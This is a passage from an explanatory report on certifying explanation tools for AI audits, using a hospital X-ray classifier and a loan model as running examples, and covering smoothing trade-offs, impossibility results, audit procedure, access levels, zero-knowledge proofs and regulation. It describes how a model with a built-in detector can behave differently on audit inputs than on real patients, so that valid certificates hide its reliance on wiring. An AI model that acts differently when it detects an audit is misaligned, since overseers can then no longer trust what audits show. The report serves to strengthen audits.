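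Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses neither a model nor training data. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights at the nearby positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some are on and others off, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. Faint noise barely changes the strong edges in an image, so an edge detector would probably get good stability certificates.

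Later work found the randomisation test less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph shows a single bird, a map of the model's real reasons and a map of the picture's outlines will both show a bird. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

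Passing the test shows only that a tool's maps depend somehow on the model's weights. A tool that used the weights to seed a random number generator and returned the noise as its map would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image model, finds that the maps change, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

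An auditor might prefer a certificate of faithfulness, but researchers do not agree on what it should guarantee. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts existing definitions by whether they penalise a tool for missing important features, for highlighting unimportant ones, or for both. An auditor looking for a shortcut such as heart-monitor wiring should worry most about missed features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" because researchers can test it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of criterion should also take into account what the rules require an explanation to disclose and why. Proofs from neural network verifiers come closest to such a certificate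 because they tie an explanation to the model's outputs throughout a region. However, they work only for small networks and small regions.

### What smoothing costs in faithfulness

Most certificates of map stability rely on smoothing, which can itself make an explanation less faithful. For example, a model with one input x might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 at a constant gradient of 50 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01 and is flat everywhere else. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.5 gives a score of about 0.80 at x = 0 and 0.48 at x = 0.5. The score changes gradually, as intended, but it understates the model's sensitivity on the slope by a factor of about 60. It also indicates sensitivity at x = 0.5, where the model has none.

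Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. A smoothed map in effect explains a different, smoother model, and they call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap".

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically has robust explanations. For any other model, smoothing makes the explanations strictly more robust, but it may also make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, and their experiments with six explanation methods support the theory.

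Whether a robust network also has stable explanations depends on what "robust" means. The adversarially trained networks of Levine and colleagues still had fragile saliency maps. This can happen because an output can stay within narrow limits while its gradient changes sharply. But Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, found that an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits had more stable and more faithful explanations by their measures.

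Yeh and colleagues also found that a little smoothing can improve faithfulness. As they increased the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, the maps became steadily more stable, while their measure of unfaithfulness first fell and then gradually rose. An auditor therefore cannot assume that smoothing always makes a map worse. But a larger certified radius usually requires more noise, and past some point more noise reduces faithfulness.

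In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) studied the same trade-off for changes in the training data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's gradient maps. Smoothing raised the average overlap from 0.06 to 0.12, so the networks shared roughly 22% of their top pixels instead of 11%. Grad-CAM maps from the two networks scored 0.87 out of 1 for visual similarity, but their top pixels overlapped by only 0.11.

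Ye and Farnia suggest favouring stability when using a model to discover patterns in data, and closeness to the original map when debugging a model. A deployment audit is more like debugging, because the hospital needs to know what this particular model relies on, even if most models trained on similar X-rays would rely on something else.

### When a stable explanation cannot guide a change

Some people want an explanation so that they can change a decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what to do differently, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution φ recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that works:

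φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

T(x) is the set of inputs that the applicant could reach by moving at most δ and that would give them the result they want. If T(x) is empty, any attribution is allowed. Fokkema and colleagues also require continuity, meaning that the attribution does not jump when x changes slightly. Continuity is a weak form of map stability because it sets no limit on how fast the attribution may change. They prove that for some models no attribution method can meet both conditions.

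One feature, the loan amount, is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a lender approves unsecured loans of up to 10 thousand and secured loans of 20 thousand or more, and rejects everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to 6 thousand.

| Amount requested (thousands) | What would work | Sign of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 and below 14 | Asking for less | Negative |
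| 14 to 16 | Either | Negative or positive |
| Above 16 and below 20 | Asking for more | Positive |

A continuous attribution that is negative just below 14 and positive just above 16 must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant who asks for that amount learns nothing from the score, although asking for either less or more would lead to approval. An attribution that jumped from negative to positive could avoid the zero, but it would give opposite advice to two applicants with almost identical requests.

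The argument applies to every attribution method, and the model does not have to be complicated. Fokkema and colleagues give a similar proof for f(x) = x² when the user wants to raise the output. SmoothGrad's score for this model is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, although moving x in either direction from there would raise the output.

They also tried LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on an automated check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, every method produced a flat map. Most gave every pixel a score of zero, while one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score. Darkening the background would have made the picture pass, but none of the maps showed this.

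The conflict disappears if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays in the set. The nearest approved input is then always unique and moves continuously with x. The lender's two separate ranges do not form a convex set, and few useful models have approved inputs that do. Fokkema and colleagues therefore suggest returning a set of attributions instead of a single one. An applicant asking for 15 thousand would learn that a request for either 5 thousand less or 5 thousand more would be approved.

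The set can still change abruptly, for example at 14 thousand, where asking for more becomes feasible. Fokkema and colleagues propose using definitions of continuity for sets, some of which allow such changes. The lender could also avoid the jump by telling every applicant the distance to both limits, even if the applicant can't reach one of them.

An auditor who checks for shortcuts also needs to know how a change would affect the decision, and here a stable score can fail for another reason. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for neural networks and other reasonably flexible models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores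 for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

With one feature, completeness alone means that an applicant can't learn from the score whether to increase or reduce that feature. If the baseline output is 0 and the output at x is 1, the score must be 1, whether the output is rising or falling at x. Proving that the score is stable doesn't add the missing information. The gradient does give the right direction, but only for very small changes.

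Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. The hospital's auditor could digitally replace the heart-monitor wiring with realistic tissue and count how many diagnoses change. This directly tests whether the model depends on the wiring, which the auditor was trying to infer from the saliency maps.

### The changes that each certificate covers

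The table shows how far the main guarantees cover changes to the input, the revealed features, the model, and the reference or example data.

| Guarantee | Input | Revealed features | Model | Reference or example data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative smoothing (Xue and colleagues) | No | Any addition of up to a few patches | No | No |
| Sampled stability rate (Jin and colleagues) | No | Most additions, with stated confidence | No | No |
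| Overlap of top pixels (Levine and colleagues) | Very small changes | No | No | No |
| Verdict for each pixel (Anani and colleagues) | Very small changes | No | No | No |
| Sufficient features found with a verifier (Wu and colleagues) | Small changes to the other features | No | No | No |
| Circuits proved with a verifier (Hadad and colleagues) | Small changes to chosen inputs | No | No | No |
| Circuits chosen by vote (*Certified Circuits*) | No | No | No | A stated number of edits to the examples |
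| Gradients projected onto the data (Anders and colleagues) | No | No | Models that match exactly on real data | No |
| SHAP with realistic filling (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, but the bound may be loose | No | Models that nearly match on realistic data | No |

No guarantee in the table covers all four kinds of change. An auditor cannot cover all four by combining guarantees, because they apply to different explanations. For example, a proof that a pixel map resists input changes and a proof that SHAP scores resist model changes do not show that either explanation resists both.

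The column for the model matters most when the developer wants to pass the audit, because most certificates take one fixed model as given. The two house-price models are both linear, so their gradient maps are stable under input changes of any size, yet each map attributes the price to a different measure of floor area. A developer could train both models and submit the one with the more convenient map, along with a valid certificate. Smoothing has the same weakness, because the proof by Anani and colleagues works for any model, including one retrained so that its maps show the number 42.

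Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. No ranking of such features can agree with every trained model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on square metres, and another produces a model that relies more on square feet. A stable ranking without ties must put one of these columns first, so it is wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining.

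Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models and to report a tie when correlated features come out equal. The averaged ranking rarely changes, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the model being audited. If the hospital's model relied entirely on wiring while most retrained copies used both wiring and lungs, the average would hide the total reliance on wiring that the auditor needs to find.

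The choice of distance measure can alter an explanation. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the same brain scans using two measures of the distance between patients' data. The classifiers distinguished functional MRI scans of people with and without autism about equally well, scoring 0.71 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, but their rankings of the important brain regions only partly agreed. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in the classifiers' behaviour, since they did not always make the same decision about the same person.

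The guarantees for revealed features are also limited because they describe the model's behaviour on masked images. On a chest X-ray, air looks black and inflamed or fluid-filled lung looks white, so blacking out a diseased patch makes it look more like healthy lung instead of removing the information. Filling the patch with grey might change the prediction, and a certificate computed with black patches would not cover that. Masking the wires of a heart monitor also leaves a black square where an X-ray of a patient without a monitor would show ordinary tissue. A certificate can therefore be correct for masked images but a poor guide to how the model behaves on real X-rays.

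### Whether stability is necessary

Supporters of certification can reply that stability is necessary but not sufficient, so an auditor should first discard the unstable tools and then judge the rest by other means. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, because different robust interpretations ought to share themes. But this assumes that robust interpretations are generally faithful. Several stable tools could instead agree because they all trace the edges in an image.

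A correct explanation can be unstable. In the two-pixel model, which outputs the larger of its two values, a correct explanation has to switch from pixel 1 to pixel 2 between (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). A tool that gave the same map for both points would be wrong about at least one.

Certification is cautious here but not very helpful. Suppose the pixel-voting method uses its default noise of 0.15 and marks the pixel with the larger gradient in each noisy copy as important. At (1, 0.99), pixel 1 wins about 52% of the votes, well short of the required 75%, so the method abstains on both pixels, the only two the model uses. SmoothGrad instead gives them 52% and 48% of the credit, which describes the model poorly at this exact point but summarizes its behavior on similar inputs well.

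A more flexible standard requires the explanation to change about as easily as the prediction does. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test of this kind by Wiegreffe and colleagues, for models that produce a label together with a written explanation. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input and check whether the labels and explanations become unstable at similar noise levels. The explanation is suspect if either it or the label changes without the other. This standard would still wrongly fault a correct explanation of the two-pixel model, whose output is 1 at both points even though the reason changes.

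The hospital's auditor does need some stability to draw conclusions about future patients from a limited set of X-rays. If an invisible change to an X-ray can shift the model's reliance from the lungs to the wiring, that inference fails even if every map is correct. In that case the model itself is unstable, which is a good reason not to deploy it. An accurate tool reveals this instability, and replacing that tool with a more stable one could hide the problem.

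The auditor therefore needs to find out whether the tool or the model is unstable. If LIME gives different explanations when run twice on the same model and the same X-ray, the tool must be at fault, and the auditor can reasonably insist on consistency. If the map changes because the X-ray changed slightly, the auditor can alter the highlighted pixels in each version and see how the output changes. In the two-pixel model, lowering pixel 1 by 0.1 at (1, 0.99) lowers the output, while lowering pixel 2 has no effect. At (0.99, 1) the reverse is true, which confirms that both maps were right.

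Whether an explanation needs feature-addition stability depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. The patches that SHAP highlighted in the goldfish photograph may be the most important ones, even though revealing one more changes the label to "axolotl". But the change disproves the stronger claim that those patches settle the prediction whichever other patches are revealed. An auditor who wants to conclude that the model can ignore the wiring needs that stronger claim to hold, and to hold for real X-rays.

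## Running a certificate in an audit

The hospital's auditor might ask for a certified saliency map for each of 10,000 test X-rays, made with the pixel-voting method of Anani and colleagues. Before anyone runs the tool, the auditor should collect the X-rays independently of the developer and choose the explanation tool, the share of pixels that counts as important, the noise, the voting threshold and the number of noisy copies. Anyone who chooses these settings after seeing the first results can keep adjusting them until the maps look good.

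The software then works in two stages. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) developed this method for models that label every pixel. The software first draws some noisy copies and guesses whether each pixel is important, then draws fresh copies and counts how many agree with the guess. Reusing the first copies would bias the test, because a guess tends to fit the copies it was based on. For each pixel, the software calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the true share of agreeing copies were no higher than the threshold. It certifies the pixel if the p-value is small enough and abstains otherwise.

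A vote on the whole map would almost never succeed. Even if each pixel independently kept its status in 99.99% of the copies, all 50,176 pixels would keep theirs in fewer than 1% of the copies.

The auditor's report might contain the entries below. The results are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint of the weights, the image-preparation code and the settings |
| Test cases | 10,000 X-rays, which the auditor collected from two hospitals |
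| Explanation tool | LRP at the input layer, with the software version |
| Threat model | Any change to the X-ray within the radius, with the model fixed |
| Settings | Top 10% of pixels, noise 0.15, threshold 0.75, 100 copies |
| Radius | 0.10, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Confidence | 99.9% for each map |
| Random seeds | The auditor drew them after the developer submitted the model |
| Result for all pixels | 5% important, 60% unimportant, 35% abstained |
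| Result for pixels showing wiring | 80% abstained |

The last row matters more than the one above it, because an auditor who reported only the overall share of abstentions would hide that the maps give almost no information about the wiring.

The developer can do the computing, but the auditor should control the random noise and ask for a record of every run. If a test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a borderline pixel, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 independent runs. A developer can even more easily make the test abstain on the wiring by using too few copies.

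### What access each certificate needs

Researchers often call a certification method "black-box" when its proof assumes nothing about how the model or the explanation tool works internally. The explanation tool may still need access to the model's internals. For example, the voting procedure in Anani and colleagues' work on circuits accepts any discovery algorithm, but the algorithm has to read the network's activations or gradients.

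Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" to describe the auditor's access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. They also describe outside-the-box access to material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. The table shows what the main guarantees require.

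| Guarantee | Access to the model | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled stability rate | Queries that return a label | Test inputs |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Queries on masked inputs | Exact settings of the deployed average |
| Pixel votes with RISE | Queries that return probabilities | Test inputs |
| Pixel votes with LRP or gradients | Activations and gradients | Test inputs |
| SHAP with realistic filling | Queries | Representative data |
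| Circuits chosen by vote | Activations, often gradients | Examples of the behaviour |
| Proofs from a verifier | Architecture and weights | Test inputs |

As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information in January 2024, developers of leading systems had given outside auditors mainly black-box access. That access would have let an auditor estimate a stability rate but not certify a gradient map or a circuit.

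Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own code on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or inviting them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. An auditor could also debug the code on a mock model before submitting it to run on the real one. This kind of access would suit certificates that need gradients, but the auditor would still have to check which model the server had loaded.

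*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the deployed system and the system cannot detect the audit.

### When the certified model must be the deployed one

A hospital that relies on multiplicative smoothing has to deploy the averaged model. With 64 masked copies per X-ray, a hospital that reads 500 X-rays a day would run the network 32,000 times a day instead of 500. This gives the hospital a lasting incentive to skip some of those runs after the audit.

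Some shortcuts void the guarantee. With λ = 1/4 and 64 window positions, each patch is visible in 16 consecutive positions. If the hospital ran only the first 16 positions to save time, one patch might be visible in all of them. That patch could then change a class score by up to 1, but the proof relies on a limit of 1/4. Running every fourth position would be safe, because each patch would still be visible in 4 of the 16 positions used. The auditor therefore needs to approve the exact averaging code and measure accuracy with it.

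A model that averages over random noise may also decline to give a diagnosis. Fischer and colleagues adapt a prediction procedure from Cohen and colleagues in which the software compares the votes for the two leading classes and abstains if chance could explain the gap. With 100 noisy copies of an X-ray, two classes and an error rate of 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes, so a 60 to 40 split gives no diagnosis. The hospital needs a rule for such patients, and the auditor should include them when reporting accuracy.

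Pixel votes avoid these problems because they smooth only the explanation. But every vote comes from a noisy copy, and a dishonest developer could exploit this with the attack that Slack and colleagues used against LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer write the attacker's model as

f(x) = f_biased(x) if d(x) = 1, and f_unbiased(x) otherwise

where d is a detector that returns 1 for real inputs and 0 for those an explanation tool has generated. In the hospital's case, the detector would look for the added noise, which is strong enough to recognise easily. The developer could send noisy X-rays to a model that uses the lungs and patients' X-rays to one that uses the wiring. Every certified map would highlight the lungs, and the certificates would be mathematically valid.

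A smoothed classifier is much less exposed to this trick, because its diagnoses for patients also come from the noisy copies.

### Confidence over many explanations

A failure probability of 0.001 applies to each explanation separately, so among 10,000 certified maps, about ten may contain a pixel that the software wrongly certified. The output doesn't show which maps these are. The actual number is probably lower, because the error rate reaches its limit only for pixels very close to the threshold.

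Ten bad maps out of 10,000 barely affect a finding that 95% of the maps highlight the lungs. They matter much more if the auditor claims that all 10,000 certificates hold, or picks out one striking map as evidence. Those claims need a failure probability that covers all the maps together.

The usual method is the Bonferroni correction. If each of N tests fails with probability at most α/N, the chance that any of them fails is at most α, even if the tests share the same noisy copies. A stricter test needs more evidence. If every copy agrees, the number of copies required to certify at threshold τ is

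n ≥ ln(α/N) / ln τ

With α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75, this gives 25 copies for a single pixel, 62 for all pixels in one map, and 94 for all pixels in 10,000 maps. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N.

But most pixels do not get unanimous votes. The next table shows the results from 100 copies for a pixel whose true vote share is 90%, well above the threshold.

| The 0.1% failure probability covers | Votes needed out of 100 | Chance of certifying the pixel |
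|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 89 | 70% |
| One map | 96 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 maps | 100 | 0.003% |

With a joint correction and only 100 copies, the software would abstain on nearly every pixel like this one. Using 600 copies would raise the chance of certifying it to about 99%. The auditor should therefore choose the number of copies after deciding how many maps the claim will cover. The failure probability limits only the chance of wrong certificates, not how often the software abstains on pixels that should get a verdict.

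Fischer and colleagues also consider the Holm correction, which gives the same overall confidence as Bonferroni and never certifies fewer pixels. It compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next smallest with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Circuits need a smaller correction because they have fewer components. Anani and colleagues calculate that covering all 3,840 candidate components of ResNet-101 takes about twice as many runs as covering one. At τ = 0.95, the formula gives 296 runs for all the components and 135 for one. Anani and colleagues used 1,000.

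The problem is more serious for the sampled stability rate, because Jin and colleagues used 90% confidence for each explanation separately. Among 10,000 estimates, as many as 1,000 could be off by more than 10 percentage points. For 90% confidence that all 10,000 are within that margin, their formula requires 611 draws per explanation instead of 150.

### Showing that the certificate belongs to the deployed model

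A developer may have many versions of a model, and a certificate for one proves nothing about the others. The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The auditor records the hash of the tested model and compares it with the hash of the file on the hospital's server. The hash should also cover the code that prepares the images and any smoothing settings.

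A matching file does not prove that the server uses it. To check this, an auditor with a copy of the weights can rerun a random sample of the hospital's past diagnoses. If another model had produced 1% of the diagnoses and the copy gave different answers for those cases, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability.

When the developer refuses to reveal the weights, a zero-knowledge proof can help because it lets someone verify a calculation on secret data without seeing the data. In ExpProof, built by Yadav and colleagues, a bank first publishes a commitment to its model, a hash-like value that prevents it from switching models later. A loan applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

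The bank could still cheat by choosing convenient random samples for LIME. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number in advance and the applicant sends another with the query. The sum of the two numbers determines the samples, so neither side can choose them.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues check the result of the final regression instead of repeating it. For any candidate solution w, the bank can supply values u and v that give a lower limit on the smallest possible error. The proof then shows that

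l(w) − g(u, v) ≤ ε

where l(w) is the error of the bank's solution, including LIME's penalty on large weights, and g(u, v) is the lower limit. If the gap is at most ε, the solution is within ε of the best one.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets about income and credit, using 300 LIME samples per explanation. They also tested BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The search is useful because an applicant learns little from ordinary LIME if every sample around them gets the same decision.

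| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check a proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

At these speeds, creating LIME proofs for 10,000 applicants one after another would take about eight days, and checking them would take about 18 minutes. But the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights, while the hospital's classifier would have millions.

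ExpProof also rounds the model's weights to four decimal places, which lowered test accuracy by about 1%. The proofs apply to this rounded model, so the bank must deploy it rather than the original.

ExpProof proves that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that the explanation is stable. Yadav and colleagues did not try to prove a stability rate, but the same technique could probably do so for these small networks. The proof would cover 150 runs of the model and a simple count, while each LIME proof covers 300 runs and a regression.

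A model with a built-in detector for noisy X-rays would still pass all these checks, because the detector would be part of the committed model. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of how the developer trained the model, which would help if the approved training procedure ruled out building in a detector.

### Checking explanations without access to the model

Outsiders who have neither a proof nor the model can still compare explanations with decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many cases this takes. They treat an explanation as a simple rule g that should match the model f within a region R around one case. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it approves people with incomes between 30 and 35 thousand and no debts. The explanation's local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which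 the rule is wrong:

L = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R ]

The auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and wants to know what share of the explanations have a local loss above some tolerance γ. The auditor can test a rule only on cases inside its region. If a region covers one case in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains one such case on average.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of cases in the smallest region the locality, λ. They give a method whose sample size, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

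1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

ε₁ is the allowed relative error in the tolerance, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the final share. With γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the second term is 250,000. If λ falls to 0.0001, the term rises to 25 million. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. For any auditor who uses far fewer than about 1/λ cases, some model and set of explanations will produce a wrong answer at least a third of the time.

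Regions tend to shrink as the number of features grows. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and another on the other two. A linear rule has a flat boundary, so it can follow the curved spheres only over a small patch. For a case on the outer sphere, the rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 features and one in about 1.2 billion with 20.

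Real data may be less difficult than nested spheres. The argument also does not cover SHAP, whose scores do not apply to a clearly defined region. Even a low local loss would not make an explanation trustworthy, because a rule can predict decisions well and still be based on the wrong reason.

An auditor who can choose the queries can avoid depending on λ by generating test cases inside the region. As with the stability rate, 150 such cases are enough for a rough estimate of one explanation's local loss. But the test cases have to be realistic, because the local loss concerns real cases and because a dishonest model could detect artificial ones.

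Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to test a model for some other property. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they reduced it substantially on average, but the worst-case results were much less encouraging. *XAudit* leaves open how to audit with incorrect explanations, so an auditor who doubts the developer cannot count on needing fewer queries.

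## Whether to require certification: rules, precedents and arguments

Certifying an explanation tool is currently voluntary for auditors. The EU's AI Act, a new Illinois law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act all deal with transparency, robustness or outside assessment, but none requires anyone to prove or measure the stability of an auditor's tools.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act places its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. The provider's instructions must state the expected level of robustness and, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The developer of the hospital's classifier could probably satisfy the second requirement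 by documenting that the product shows a Grad-CAM map with each diagnosis. It would not have to report whether the map moves when the X-ray changes slightly.

*Article 15*, in the same Commission edition, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and to resist attacks, including adversarial examples. If the saliency map is part of the product, a lawyer could argue that it counts as an output and needs the same protection. That argument doesn't extend to an auditor's own copy of LIME. The duty to resist attacks concerns those by "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't cover a developer who trains the model to produce innocent-looking maps. Even for the systems themselves, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

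*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a person significantly affected by a decision a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. A rejected loan applicant therefore has it, but a patient does not if the X-ray classifier is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The article sets no stability test, so a court may have to decide whether an explanation is meaningful if a trivial change to the application would have reversed the explanation.

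Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Provision | Systems | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 15 | Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Most of Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

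Applicants may not be able to use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives the same date for this right. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply to Annex III until December 2027.

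Under the Omnibus, a system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

Legislators said the delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards in ten areas, including transparency, robustness and conformity assessment. The quality management standard came into force in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page still lists the accuracy and robustness standard as a draft. Such a standard could include a stability test for built-in explanations without any change to the Act.

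### Audit laws in Illinois and New York

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent duty in California or New York.

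The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and describe the methodology in a report. The audit covers the company's compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and does not directly assess whether its models are safe. An auditor could still question the interpretability tools behind a company's risk assessment, but the audit provisions set no test for such tools, and there seems to be no generally accepted standard for them.

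New York requires less. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but not to hire an auditor. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and bring the state's law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office that administers the law may consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps, without new legislation, ask developers to disclose how stable their tools are.

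Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably protect a developer who honestly reports today that an interpretability tool found no sign of deception, even if the tool later turns out to be unstable. It would offer less protection once the tool's instability was common knowledge, because relying on the tool would no longer be reasonable.

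Proposals for auditing standards go further than these laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the audited company. The levels grade whole audits and don't specify how an auditor should decide whether to trust a particular explanation tool.

### An international standard for robustness

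ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a guide to formal methods for neural networks (ISO, 2023). It distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, from proving it, which requires the kind of formal analysis that neural network verifiers perform.

The standard also defines relevance as the importance of an input's impact on the output compared with all other inputs, which is close to what an attribution reports. But the standard covers properties of the network, and a network can be robust even if the tool that explains it is not. The standard also states that a guarantee about one test image does not extend to the others. In one of its examples, which fits the hospital well, two scans of the same patient are never identical, if only because the patient's orientation can shift slightly. As the tables of certified radii showed, current certificates for saliency maps cover far smaller changes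 than such a shift.

### How aviation qualifies a tool

In 2011 RTCA, a US standards organisation, published two documents on when aircraft software developers can trust a tool's output. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, sets out the evidence needed at each of five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

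The level depends on how much harm the software could cause and on what an error in the tool could do.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result justifies dropping other steps | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
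| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight code could insert an error into the aircraft, while one that searches the code for possible divisions by zero could only miss an error. A missed error is more likely to reach the aircraft if the manufacturer uses a clean result from that search to drop a separate set of tests. Tools in the two upper rows therefore require more evidence.

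At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do in its intended setting and shows that it does so, without needing records of how the supplier built it. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements and development. TQL-1 requires evidence comparable to that required for the most critical flight software.

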